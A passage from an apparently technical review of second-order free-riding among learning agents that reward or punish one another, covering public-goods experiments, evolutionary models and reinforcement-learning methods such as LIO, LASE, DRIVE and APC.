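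Ten leaders punished both non-contributors and followers who withheld support, and their groups cooperated most. Seven punished only non-contributors and received little support. A leader with no supporters had 20 tokens and could take only 40 from a follower, less than the 60 the follower had saved by not contributing. Five leaders punished only followers who withheld support. They earned about as much as the first ten leaders, but finished an average of 42.8 tokens ahead of their followers, compared with 5.2 for the first ten. Ozono and colleagues classified the leaders' styles afterwards rather than assigning them, so the comparison cannot show that the leaders' choices caused the followers' behaviour. It does show how a leader can profit from the fund without providing the public good, a position similar to that of a shaper that extorts its learners.

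### Staying out and shutting others out

When participation is voluntary, people can stay out of the joint enterprise and receive a small, safe income. If defectors are common, staying out earns more than taking part, so defectors become less common and contributors get another chance to spread. This can help punishers get started, but it doesn't remove their disadvantage against contributors who don't punish. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, report that in very large populations, punishment funds rarely emerge even when participation is optional, because of these second-order free-riders. In their model, adding a matching fund that rewards cooperation could overcome this obstacle. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) describes earlier modelling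 in which those who stayed out punished contributors and so prevented cooperators from displacing them.

Sasaki and Uchida propose excluding defectors from the benefits. In the group of five from the start of this section, a lone excluder among four defectors contributes 1, shuts out the other four and keeps the whole 3. The excluder gains 2 minus the cost of excluding four people, and so does better than the defectors if excluding each person costs less than 0.5. Exclusion can therefore spread from a single member, unlike costly fines.

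Exclusion doesn't eliminate second-order free-riding, though. A contributor in the same group as an excluder gets the same enlarged share without spending anything on exclusion. Excluders can still have the higher average payoff across the population, because when exclusion is perfect they never share the good with defectors, while other contributors sometimes end up in groups without an excluder. If excluders also have to spend resources on monitoring when nobody is defecting, Sasaki and Uchida find that plain contributors displace them, and full cooperation is no longer stable. Exclusion also works only for goods that the providers can withhold, and the neighbours on the private road can't easily withhold lamplight.

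### Paying people to punish or reward

An outside institution could subsidize punishers enough to offset their disadvantage. In Nguyen and colleagues' equation, a subsidy given only to punishers gives them a higher payoff than plain cooperators whenever it exceeds ε·y. The model also includes rewarders, who cooperate and give up some of their own payoff to raise that of other cooperators.

Nguyen and colleagues tested subsidies in simulations of 10,000 players on a grid. Each player faced its four neighbours in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and tended to copy neighbours with higher payoffs. Subsidising plain cooperators, the second-order free-riders, worked no better than having no institution. Subsidising both punishers and rewarders produced the most cooperation, and plain cooperators died out. These gains required strong peer incentives. When punishing or rewarding someone cost 0.6 and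 changed the target's payoff by only 0.4 or 1, cooperation fell towards zero under every subsidy. When the target's payoff changed by 3, several subsidies helped considerably. The institution could also penalise players, but only penalising defectors worked consistently, and penalising punishers lowered cooperation.

Punishment increased cooperation more than reward did, but reward was better for total welfare because punishment costs both parties, while a reward benefits the recipient. A punisher's costs fall as defectors disappear, but a rewarder's handicap, ε·(1 − y), grows as cooperation spreads because there are more people to reward.

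The institution has no free-rider problem in this model because Nguyen and colleagues assume that it always acts and cannot be outcompeted. In a real group, someone would have to fund it, which raises the problem of the common fund again.

Paying people to punish may also make their punishment less effective. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) reports an experiment with 950 participants in which one player chose whether to keep $20 or share it equally with another. Players shared less often when a third person would receive a bonus for punishing them than when there was no punisher. In a repeated version, paid punishers punished 72% of selfish decisions and 23% of equal splits, compared with 51% and 8% for unpaid punishers. Sharing dropped in the first round with a paid punisher, before anyone had experienced the punishment, and Alam and Rai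 conclude that payment obscures the punisher's motives. A naive learner responds only to its own rewards, so fines for cooperating would affect it but the punisher's motives would not.

### Punishment that recruits cooperators

Punishment in Nguyen and colleagues' model lowers a defector's payoff, which makes others less likely to copy the defector, but it doesn't lead the defector to cooperate with the punisher. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, call this effect "fitness reduction" and contrast it with "labor recruitment", in which a punished free-rider starts to cooperate. Recruitment is the closer parallel to shaping, because the punisher gives up some payoff now to change what someone else does later and may recover the loss.

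Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had already analysed recruitment in 1992. If punishers gain more in the long run than they lose by punishing, they can coexist with plain cooperators and free-riders. Rare punishers do well because each one gets many free-riders to cooperate. As punishers become common, plain cooperators do better by leaving the work to them, and free-riders then increase as plain cooperators become more numerous. If the private gain from punishing is too small, both punishment and cooperation disappear. Case (a) of the worked example has the same logic as the coexistence result, since an agent is better off shaping only when nobody else does.

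Krasnow and colleagues simulated recruitment over 10,000 generations in groups of 5 to 25. An agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives every group member a benefit, which varied between 0.2 and 1. An agent that punishes a free-rider loses 1 and takes only 0.9 from it, so a punisher can't get ahead merely by hurting its target more than itself. Each agent inherits a probability of cooperating unprompted and a probability of punishing any given free-rider. It also remembers which agents have punished it, and always cooperates when one of them is in its group.

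In a typical run, groups had five members, the benefit was 0.8 and two agents could expect to meet about 50 more times. The probability of punishing rose from 10% to about 20%, and unprompted cooperation rose from 10% to about 90%. Each agent usually left a free-rider alone, but a free-rider had a 59% chance of being punished by at least one of the other four. In groups of 20, agents punished only about 10% of free-riders, and total cooperation still reached 90% or more. When Krasnow and colleagues removed the agents' memory, so that punishment could no longer induce anyone to cooperate, punishment almost vanished and unprompted cooperation stayed at 2–3%.

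A rough calculation for the typical run shows why recruiting an agent benefits the punisher. At the start, an agent cooperates unprompted only one time in ten. If nobody else has punished it, a fine that lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 produces about 45 extra acts of cooperation over 50 meetings, each worth 0.8 to the punisher, or about 36 in total. If another member who is always present has already recruited the same agent, a second fine adds nothing. This probably explains part of why the punishment rates that evolved were low, since an agent gains less from punishing when others punish more often. Second-order free-riding thus persists in the model, limiting how much each agent punishes without causing punishment to collapse.

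The benefit is also only partly public, because the punisher receives it more often than any particular bystander does. In the run just described, agents came from populations of 50 and joined new groups every round, and a fine made a recruited agent cooperate only when its punisher was present. Any particular bystander would have been there only about one time in 16 when the fine took effect. Krasnow and colleagues found that more punishment evolved when groups kept changing than when they stayed fixed, which they attribute to the continual supply of free-riders not yet recruited. The punisher's advantage over bystanders may also have contributed. A naive learner that uses one strategy with everyone would cooperate even with agents that had done nothing to teach it, so shaping such a learner comes closer to providing a public good than punishment does in this model.

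Krasnow and colleagues' model also fixes how agents respond to punishment. After a single fine, an agent cooperates for life whenever the punisher is present, and agents cannot evolve to ignore fines or hold out until someone else gives in. Shapers have the same advantage over naive learners, whose learning rule stays the same however much others exploit it.

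## Agents that pay others to cooperate

Some shapers pay learners to cooperate, which makes the cost of shaping explicit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced an early method of this kind, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. Later methods have outperformed LIO, but its experiments show when an agent will pay for cooperation on its own and when it might let another agent pay instead.

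### How LIO learns what to pay

A LIO agent has two parts. Its policy chooses actions in the game, as a naive learner's does. Its incentive function takes in what the other agents are doing and sets a reward for each of them, between zero and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and reward one another according to their incentive functions.
2. Each agent updates its policy as a naive learner would, counting the rewards it received from others as well as those from the game.
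3. The agents play a second episode with their new policies.
4. Each giver takes its own reward from the game in the second episode, subtracts a weighted charge for what it gave away in the first, and adjusts its incentive function to raise the result.

For the last step, the giver needs to know how its payments affected its own reward through the recipients' learning. If each agent's strategy is a single number θ and giver i's incentive function is a single number η, this effect is

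Σⱼ (∂θ̂ⱼ/∂ηᵢ) · (∂Jᵢ/∂θ̂ⱼ),

where θ̂ⱼ is recipient j's strategy after its update and Jᵢ is the giver's reward from the game. As in LOLA's shaping gradient, the first bracket measures influence on the recipient and the second what that influence is worth to the giver. The benefit to third parties is again missing, so a LIO agent has too little reason to pay when others share the gain.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2, a recipient learns to cooperate if it gets more than 1 extra for doing so. Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents learn to cooperate in this game if making payments doesn't reduce the payer's own reward. In 20 training runs, the agents' combined reward came close to −2, the total for mutual cooperation.

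The outcome was different when a LIO agent was paired with a naive learner, which couldn't pay. The LIO agent defected and the learner cooperated, for a combined reward near −3. The LIO agent had no reason to cooperate because nobody was paying it to. This is the reverse of second-order free-riding, since the agent pays for another's cooperation but doesn't cooperate itself. With a payment of just over 1, the LIO agent would end up with about −1 and the learner with about −2, the same as the learner would get under mutual defection, so the LIO agent would keep almost all the gain.

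### One winner pays alone

Yang and colleagues designed a game called the Escape Room to show why such payments might be necessary. Agents can stay where they are, go to a lever or go to a door. An agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever and gets 10 for going through the open door. The door opens only if enough other agents pull the lever. The episode ends when an agent exits or after five steps.

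The best possible total is 10 − 1 = 9 with two players and one required lever-puller, and 8 with three players and two required lever-pullers. Groups of LIO agents came close to both totals over 20 runs. Ordinary naive learners stayed put or rushed to the closed door. Naive learners that could give rewards as one of their regular actions succeeded only in some runs, because they counted only rewards within the current episode, whereas giving a reward changes the recipient's behaviour in later episodes.

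Each of these games has a single winner. If it pays every lever-puller just over 1, it still keeps almost 9 in the two-player game and almost 8 in the three-player game. Like the member in Olson's analysis who gains enough to provide a good alone, the winner has reason to make all the payments itself. It also has no reason to wait for another agent to pay, because no other agent benefits from the open door. Yang and colleagues describe one three-player run in which the eventual winner paid both of the others.

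The agent that uses the door may not have to fully compensate the one that pulls the lever. In a version with fixed roles, a LIO agent could use the door and a naive learner could pull the lever. Their combined return again came close to 9, but the learner's average return was below zero, so the payments it received didn't make up for what it lost by pulling. Yang and colleagues explain that early payments had taught the learner to pull, and by the time payments fell, it was exploring too little to go back to staying put.

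### Two winners and one bill

With five players and three lever-pullers, two agents can win. The illustrative table uses the game's payoffs, rounds the price of each pull to 1 and assumes that both winners leave in the same step.

| Who pays the lever-pullers | Winner A | Winner B | Each lever-puller | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays all three | 7 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| A and B split the cost | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 | 17 |
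| Nobody pays, so nobody pulls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each winner would pay the full 3 if sure that the other would not, but would prefer the other to pay. If each must pay all or nothing, this is a volunteer's dilemma with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 3. In the randomised equilibrium, each pays nothing with probability 0.3, so the door stays shut 9% of the time.

LIO agents can also make partial payments. The door then stays open however the two winners divide the cost, as long as their payments add up to just over 1 for each pull, so the winners have a bargaining problem. If the door's reward were only 2, neither winner would pay 3 alone, but each would gain 0.5 if they split it evenly, which would make paying a stag hunt.

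Under LIO's learning rule, both winners have a reason to cut their payments. Once the lever-pullers are in the habit of pulling, a small cut saves the winner reward and barely changes what they do. The winner that cuts faster could leave the other making most of the payments. The underpaid learner in the fixed-role game suggests that payments could fall a lot before the lever-pullers stopped.

Yang and colleagues report that LIO reached the best possible total in the five-player game, but they identify which agents paid only for single runs of the two-player and three-player games. The five-player total doesn't show whether one winner free-rode on the other, because payments cancel out and the total is 17 whether one winner pays or both do. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, later reported that LIO did not scale well beyond two or three agents, and attributed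 the unstable cooperation they observed to second-order free-riding.

### Paying someone to clean the river

Cleanup is a more complex game, in which agents collect apples worth 1 each beside a polluted river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up and stop growing above a certain level. Every episode starts above that level. Agents can remove waste with a cleaning beam but get no reward for it, and in Yang and colleagues' version they have to leave the apples and go to the river to do so.

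Yang and colleagues trained pairs of agents on two maps, with five runs for each method. Naive learners learned to clean but then competed for the apples. Pairs of LIO agents divided the work: one cleaned while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected far more apples than the naive learners, and nearly as many as a single controller directing both agents.

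The harvester sometimes rewarded the wrong actions. When Yang and colleagues tested its incentive function on scripted agents, it at first gave more reward for removing waste than for firing the beam and missing. Late in training it also rewarded misses, probably because the harvester's real partner no longer missed and the function had stopped distinguishing misses from successful shots.

With more than two agents, several harvesters can pay the same cleaner. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang et al., 2024) studies a method called LASE in Cleanup with four agents. A LASE agent gives away part of its own reward, and a formula sets each co-player's share according to how much that co-player's latest action improved the giver's prospects. In the run the paper presents in detail, one agent did all the cleaning and the other three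 all paid it. None of the three could choose to leave payment to the others, because the formula set the gifts.

Kong and colleagues also placed one LASE agent among three naive learners. A group of four naive learners earned almost nothing. With the LASE agent's gifts, one of the three took up cleaning, and the other two collected apples alongside the LASE agent without giving anything. One agent's gifts thus provided a good for the whole group. The two apple collectors had no way to give gifts, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents that can give will wait for each other to give.

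### How much the payer really loses

Kong and colleagues point out that LIO does not subtract the rewards an agent gives to others from the agent's own reward. Instead, it applies a separate penalty to the incentive function, with a weight the experimenters choose. In the Escape Room, the penalty had full weight, but its learning rate was one tenth of the benefit's. In Cleanup the weight was 0.0001, so giving away the equivalent of 100 apples added a penalty of only 0.01. In the prisoner's dilemma the weight was zero. The harvester's giving in Cleanup is therefore weak evidence that a self-interested agent would reward others if the full amount were deducted from its own reward.

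Yang and colleagues kept the weight low because a heavier charge could drive payments to zero at the start of training, before givers or recipients had learned what payments do. Without any charge, agents might make payments that serve no purpose.

The problem arises because LIO looks only one update ahead. Suppose a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates half the time, and each extra unit of payment raises its chance of cooperating by 0.001 per update. Offering 0.1 more for cooperation reduces the giver's reward by 0.05 a round on average. After one update, the extra cooperation adds only 0.0002 a round, 250 times less. The learner retains what it has learned, so the gain builds up over many updates, but a LIO agent that counted its payments in full would stop paying long before that happened. Yang and colleagues suggest having the giver account for a longer series of updates.

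LIO also depends on the size of the rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) found that LIO achieved high cooperation in the standard prisoner's dilemma but deteriorated when the payoffs were rescaled, even though defecting was still the better choice for each player. Yang and colleagues had capped payments at 3 in a game where a player gives up 1 by cooperating. If the game's rewards were ten times larger, the player would give up 10, and the largest payment would no longer make up for it.

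Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, has agents exchange the differences between their rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and its victim. The victim benefits from enforcing the rule, so it has no reason to leave enforcement to others. However, the method relies on agents reporting their rewards truthfully.

### Gifts from agents that do not shape

Giving rewards is shaping only if the giver takes into account how the rewards affect learning. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) let naive learners give rewards as an ordinary action. Ten agents collected apples in a game called Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly when few remain nearby, and not at all once agents have stripped an area bare. Agents could "tag" others with a beam that removed them from the game for 25 steps. Each gift was worth 1, split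 equally among all agents within range.

Lupu and Precup compared three ways of funding gifts. Agents either gave from their own reward, had a budget of 40 per episode that they could not keep for themselves, or earned one unit of such a budget for every two apples they collected. Agents eventually almost stopped giving under all three rules. Lupu and Precup explain this as free-riding, since each agent does best by accepting others' gifts and spending its own time collecting apples.

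Saving reward can't be the whole explanation, because agents with budgets lost only time by giving. They also had little to gain, because they could not tell one another apart and a gift went to everyone in range, so they could not reward only an agent that had left apples to regrow. Lupu and Precup suggest that lasting generosity would require some way to identify "cheaters" who take gifts without giving any. LIO avoids part of this problem by paying each agent separately according to that agent's action.

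Agents that gave gifts out of their own reward avoided the collapse in apple stocks that lasted about 2,000 episodes in the other groups. This was partly a side effect of training, which forced agents to try actions at random, including giving gifts, so they learned early to tag any agent in range. Tagging later helped them limit the number of agents collecting apples.

### Binding offers

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) note in *Get It in Writing* that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria (the outcomes in which no player gains by changing strategy alone), because an agent that gives rewards can stop at any time. Gifting can still affect which equilibrium learners reach. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) found that it made selfish learners more likely to reach the better equilibrium in risky coordination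 games.

Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, analysed players who make binding promises, before a game starts, to make payments that depend on what others do. The outcome can be inefficient even if everyone has full information and making these promises costs nothing. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, such one-sided promises fail to produce cooperation.

Christoffersen and colleagues let one agent propose a contract that takes effect only if every agent accepts it. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the contract makes a defector pay a cooperator 1.5, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. In Cleanup, the proposer could offer a fixed payment for each polluted square that others clean. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if agents can observe the whole game and choose from a wide enough range of contracts, they reach the highest possible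 total reward in every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats.

Because the contract needs unanimous consent, an agent that refuses to pay its share cancels it for everyone, so it cannot free-ride on what the others pay for. But the proposer can then offer each of the others no more than they would get without a contract, and in the theoretical result it keeps the entire gain. In the five-player Escape Room, where everyone earns 0 if nobody pays, the proposer would end up with all 17. Agents would then compete to propose rather than wait for someone else to, although in this model the rules determine who proposes.

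Language-model agents in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) achieved about 80% of the possible gain from full cooperation when they proposed payment contracts and voted on them.

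## Free-riding on other agents' rewards and punishments

The experiments with LIO don't show whether agents will rely on one another to reward cooperation when all of them can do so. Dong and colleagues studied this question more directly, first in a one-step game and then in Cleanup and Harvest.

### Why learners stop punishing

In the one-step game, each of ten agents chooses one of four actions. A contributor gives up 1 unit of reward and adds 3 to a pot that all participants share equally. A defector takes its share without contributing. A punisher contributes and gives up another 0.35 to impose a fine of 2 on defectors. A nonparticipant gets a fixed reward of 1 and no share of the pot.

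An agent's expected reward is the average of the rewards for the four actions, weighted by how often it chooses each. The gradient towards an action, meaning how fast expected reward rises as the agent chooses that action more often, is therefore that action's own expected reward. Punishing and merely contributing bring the same share of the pot and the same cost of 1, so these cancel and only the cost of the fines remains. If dⱼ is the probability that agent j defects,

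gradient towards punishing − gradient towards merely contributing = −0.35 · Σⱼ dⱼ,

where j runs over the other nine agents. If each of them defects with probability 0.2, the sum is 1.8 and the gap is −0.63. A learner that follows its gradient shifts from punishing towards merely contributing.

The payoffs in the simulations were smaller because they depend on the shares of defectors and punishers in the group. A punisher loses 0.035 for each defector it punishes, and the defector loses 0.2. The appendix therefore divides the gap by ten, which gives −0.063 in the example. This matches the punisher's disadvantage in Nguyen and colleagues' model.

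If nobody defects, a punisher has nobody to fine, so the gap vanishes. As in Sasaki and Uchida's account, it reappears whenever an agent occasionally defects, and punishing gradually becomes rarer. This decline matters because deterrence takes several punishers. With the simulation payoffs and everyone participating, an agent that stops contributing saves 0.7, since it would have got back only 0.3 of the 1 it contributed, but it loses 0.2 to each punisher. Contributing is therefore better only if at least four of the other nine agents punish.

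Dong and colleagues calculated where learning leads from different starting mixes of the four actions, and found none that ended in stable cooperation. Changing the main parameters by 20% did not change this result. When punishers also fined contributors who did not punish, some starting mixes led to stable cooperation.

### What a learning-aware punisher would count

The derivation holds the other agents' probabilities of defecting fixed, so it describes naive learners. A learning-aware agent would also account for how its fines change what the others do next.

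Dong and colleagues derived this extra term for a version in which everyone participates and decides separately whether to contribute and whether to punish. If the others' learning steps have size β, an agent that punishes with certainty raises each other agent's probability of contributing by 0.2β at the next update. Each contribution is worth 0.3 to the punisher, so with nine others the gain is 9 × 0.2β × 0.3 = 0.54β, plus a small saving on fines. If the others still defect with probability 0.2 after the update, punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.063. The extra term outweighs this loss if β is above roughly 0.12. Below that, even a learning-aware agent that looks one update ahead would rather not punish. Dong and colleagues likewise conclude that the direction of learning depends on the learning rate, but they do not determine where learning leads over many updates.

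With β at 0.01, punishing once raises the punisher's payoff by only 0.0054 a round, but if the learners keep what they have learned, these gains make up for what it lost by punishing after about 12 rounds. A patient shaper could therefore want to punish where a naive learner would not.

The extra term doesn't remove the second-order problem, because each new contribution is also worth 0.3 to every agent that left the punishing to others. As in the worked model, another potential shaper's incentive to punish depends on how many contributions its own fines would add, which is none once the existing punishers can keep everyone contributing.

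### Some agents pay the cleaners, others only benefit

In the longer games, Dong and colleagues let every agent reward, punish or ignore each of the others at every step. An incentive that changed the recipient's reward by 1 reduced the giver's own reward by 0.1. They chose 0.1 because agents stopped giving incentives when this reduction was much larger and gave them indiscriminately when it was much smaller.

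Each agent learned to give incentives by estimating their effect on its own reward from the game, minus the reward it gave up to provide them. It did not model how the recipients learned, so these agents were naive learners that could reward and punish, rather than shapers like LIO agents.

In one five-agent run of Cleanup, agents spent the first 2 million steps exploring and occasionally rewarded a cleaner by chance. Over the next 1.3 million steps, some agents learned to reward cleaners, while others typically gave nothing but still benefited from the cleaner river. The group's return rose and fell repeatedly during this phase. Dong and colleagues attribute the swings to second-order free-riding, in which agents that give rewards do worse than those that don't, so rewards dwindle and the cleaners then stop cleaning. They also found that rewards to cleaners swung widely in three-agent Cleanup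 without the remedy described below.

This is closer to a direct observation of second-order free-riding than anything in the experiments with LIO. The swings alone are weaker evidence, because they can have other causes. In Yang and colleagues' two-agent Cleanup, a cleaner also stopped cleaning for a while, and they attribute such lapses to rewards for the wrong actions. That game had only one harvester, so no other harvester could have free-ridden on its rewards. An experiment that allowed only one of several harvesters to give rewards could distinguish the two explanations. If the swings continued, they could not be caused by harvesters free-riding on each other's rewards.

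### Making similar agents give similar incentives

Dong and colleagues' remedy draws on homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. A clustering algorithm first groups agents by their recent behaviour, such as how many apples they picked and how much waste they removed. An extra term in each agent's training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, then penalises the agent for treating third parties differently from how others in its cluster do. If one harvester rewards a cleaner, the other harvesters learn to reward that cleaner too.

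In the one-step game, the equivalent rule moves an agent towards punishing or merely contributing, whichever is more common among the others. Suppose every agent punishes with probability 0.5, merely contributes with probability 0.3 and defects with probability 0.2. If the strength of conformity is 0.2, the rule adds 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.12 in favour of punishing, which outweighs the 0.063 against it. If we swap the first two probabilities, the same 0.12 counts against punishing and speeds up its decline. Conformity thus protects punishers where they are already common. As Dong and colleagues strengthened conformity, the proportion of starting mixes that led to cooperation rose to about 40% and levelled off.

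In the five-agent Cleanup run, the added term was present from the start but took time to have an effect. After about 3.3 million steps, agents near the apples began to reward cleaners together and to punish agents that stood beside the waste without cleaning it. By 3.9 million steps, cooperation was stable, with three agents harvesting apples and rewarding two cleaners. Agents with the added term also learned to cooperate in ten-agent Harvest, where they had to leave enough apples for the supply to regrow.

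Removing the term lowered the group's return considerably, especially in larger groups. In Cleanup with five and ten agents, the return fell below that of every other method in the comparison, including selfish learners. Free-riding alone would not explain so large a fall, because a group in which everyone stopped giving incentives should do about as well as selfish learners. The selfish learners used a different learning algorithm, and agents that could give incentives had more to learn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of free-riding.

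A more basic objection is that the experimenters imposed the preference for conformity by giving the added term to every agent. An agent without the term could stop rewarding the cleaners and save 0.1 on each unit of reward while the other harvesters kept rewarding them. The second-order problem would therefore return if agents could choose their own training, because a self-interested agent would have a reason to leave the term out.

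Dong and colleagues defend homophily against the alternatives, though they don't claim it is the only solution. They argue that changing the rules of the game abandons the question of how cooperation emerges. Tit-for-tat and partner selection are fragile because they require agents to tell cooperation from defection while still learning both. Altruism may create further dilemmas at higher levels. Conformity avoids these difficulties, since agents need not identify defectors or punish those who fail to punish. The argument is good if one designer trains the whole group, but it doesn't answer the objection if the agents have different owners, because each owner would gain by leaving conformity to the others.

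### Do learned incentives work in larger groups?

Yang and colleagues wrote that LIO "scales well to larger groups", based on the five-player Escape Room and on computation, which grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Later comparisons were less favourable.

| Test | Agents | Result for LIO |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: Escape Room | 5 | Reached the best possible total |
| Dong and colleagues: Cleanup | 3 | Learned to cooperate within 2 million steps |
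| Dong and colleagues: Cleanup | 5 and 10 | Less effective |
| Kong and colleagues: Cleanup | 4 | Well below LASE |
| Altmann and colleagues: Coin Game | 4 | Less cooperative than DRIVE |
| Altmann and colleagues: Harvest | 12 | Less cooperative than DRIVE |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Escape Room has three positions and a prize ten times as large as the penalty for pulling the lever, so agents can easily discover a useful reward to offer each other. Cleanup requires long sequences of actions. When Dong and colleagues went from three agents to five, they also enlarged the map from 100 squares to 450 and cut the probability of an apple regrowing from 30% to 5%, so the drop in LIO's performance may partly reflect the harder game.

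*D3C* (2020), which presents a competing method, points out that each LIO agent also needs the policies, incentive functions and returns of all the others, and argues that this makes LIO hard to scale. Yang and colleagues tested a version whose agents instead estimated one another's policies from observed behaviour. It solved the two-player and three-player Escape Rooms, but more slowly.

Even LIO's success in small groups is open to question. *D3C* reports that ordinary learners came close to the best possible return in two-agent Cleanup, which it describes as a restricted version of the game, whereas Yang and colleagues had found that ordinary learners fell short. If ordinary learners can do that well, the two-agent version is a poor test of whether incentives are necessary.

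The methods that did better in larger groups leave agents less freedom over whether to give. LASE, which Kong and colleagues also ran with eight agents, sets gifts by a formula. DRIVE exchanges rewards by a fixed rule, and the homophily term pushes agents to copy one another. Free-riding in LIO could explain this pattern, but the difficulty of learning an incentive function from scratch could explain it equally well. None of these comparisons separates the two explanations.

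### Punishing only when it seems to work

Punishers can also lose less reward by punishing selectively. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called APC. A neural network learns which actions by another agent would most reduce the punisher's reward, and APC treats those actions as defections. The worse the defection, the larger the fine and the more reward the punisher gives up to impose it. In a public goods game, an agent that contributed nothing received the full fine, and one that contributed a fifth of its money received 70% of the fine.

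APC also adjusts how often it punishes. It starts by punishing every defection and then compares how often the other agent defects in successive periods. The more periods pass without a drop in defections, the less likely it is to punish. Against opponents programmed always to defect, APC agents punished often at first and less often later.

Tang and colleagues proved that APC agents learn to contribute in the public goods game. The proof doesn't address free-riding on punishment, because the cost of punishing is the same whether an agent contributes or defects and so cancels out. With five players, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3, the gradient towards contributing is 0.6 − 1 + 4δ, where δ is the fine from each of the other four players. It is positive whenever δ exceeds 0.1. This result assumes that all four follow the rule and punish. APC agents do not choose whether to follow the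 rule, so the proof doesn't establish whether an agent would do better by contributing without punishing.

Adjusting the frequency made little difference when all agents used APC. In the Coin Game, the group's return was 24.628 with the adjustment and 24.617 without it, and the differences in three other games were similarly small. Agents that all face punishment soon learn to avoid it, so there are few defections to punish either way. The adjustment helped mainly against opponents that did not respond to punishment.

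APC therefore reduces the payoff that agents lose by punishing but doesn't remove the reason to wait for others to punish. If the punishers in Dong and colleagues' game punished only half of the time, the gap in the example would shrink from −0.063 to about −0.032, and contributing without punishing would still give a higher payoff. A learning-aware agent that knew APC gives up on stubborn defectors could also keep defecting until the fines stopped.

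The same experiments show that a lack of punishment is not necessarily free-riding. One comparison method used a separate network to decide whom to punish and trained its agents to maximise the group's total reward. These agents had no selfish reason to leave punishment to others, but they did not learn to punish effectively in any of the four games.

An agent has a reason to wait for others to punish unless punishing leaves it better off than not punishing. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) tested punishment at a loss and at a profit in groups of five learners that played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Punishing reduced an agent's payoff by 10. In one version, an agent that punished a defector got 7 back, for a net loss of 3. The learners did not take up punishment and cooperation failed, even when punishing defectors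 improved an agent's reputation and agents could choose partners by reputation. In the other version, the punisher got 12 back, for a net gain of 2, and cooperation emerged under every combination of rules tested. The first result shows that these learners would not punish at a loss. It isn't evidence that they were waiting for one another to punish, because the same thing could happen if only one agent were able to punish.

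Profitable punishment also has a limit, because punishers earn nothing from it once the defectors are gone. When players could punish only their own partners, punishment declined as cooperation spread, and some defection remained. Without partner selection, defection and punishment in these groups also rose and fell together in small cycles.

DRIVE needs no outside subsidy, because the defector's victim collects the penalty. Altmann and colleagues point out that the penalty depends only on the most exploited neighbour, so it does not weaken as the group grows, and one honest response is enough to impose it. But a neighbour that exaggerates its losses can also penalise an agent that has done nothing wrong.

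## One shaper or several among naive learners

An agent can leave shaping to others only if another agent in its group can shape. In the experiments with payments and fines, either all agents could shape or only one could. In work presented at a 2023 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Souly and colleagues varied the number of shapers in a group and filled the other places with naive learners. This is close to the situation of A and B in the worked model.

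### Four games for three to five players

Souly and colleagues used four games, each with three, four and five players. Their prisoner's dilemma uses the worked model's payoffs, 2 for each co-player that cooperates plus 1 for defecting. In snowdrift, each player chooses whether to shovel a road blocked by snow. One player can clear it for everyone, and those who shovel split a fixed amount of work. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player that expects nobody else to shovel does better by shovelling.

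The other two games, tragedy of the commons and stag hunt, have a threshold: cooperation succeeds only if more than half of the players cooperate. That means two out of three, three out of four or three out of five. Cooperating costs 3 in both games. In the commons game, everyone gets 5 if enough players cooperate. In the stag hunt, each cooperator adds 6 to a catch that all players share equally, provided that enough of them hunt. (The formula in the appendix would let two hunters out of four succeed, which contradicts the text.)

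Each episode lasts 100 rounds, and a SHAPER agent updates its network after each trial of 1,000 episodes. Souly and colleagues compared SHAPER with LOLA and with groups of only naive learners.

### One shaper in a growing group

In most of the games, a lone SHAPER agent raised the group's total reward more than a lone LOLA agent did. It exploited its co-players in every three-player game, but did so less consistently in larger groups, especially in the two threshold games. As group size increased, groups with either agent lost their advantage over groups without a shaper.

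The payoffs of the commons game suggest why thresholds are difficult. Cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 3, and raises it by 5 only if the player is decisive, meaning that the others are exactly one cooperator short of the threshold. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if the player is decisive more than 60% of the time. If the others each cooperate at random half of the time, a player is decisive 50% of the time in a group of three and 37.5% of the time in a group of four or five. Naive learners that start by playing at random therefore drift towards defection at every group size, and more strongly in the larger groups.

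Souly and colleagues point out that the commons game should be easier with five players than with four, because random play reaches the threshold 50% of the time with five and 31% of the time with four. But the larger group doesn't give an individual learner more reason to cooperate, since its choice is decisive equally often in both groups.

When SHAPER could not exploit the other agents, it sometimes accepted a lower reward to avoid an outcome that was bad for everyone. A lone shaper may therefore provide a public good even when this lowers its own reward, as Olson's analysis allows. This result does not show whether it would still do so with another shaper in the group.

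### More shapers in the prisoner's dilemma

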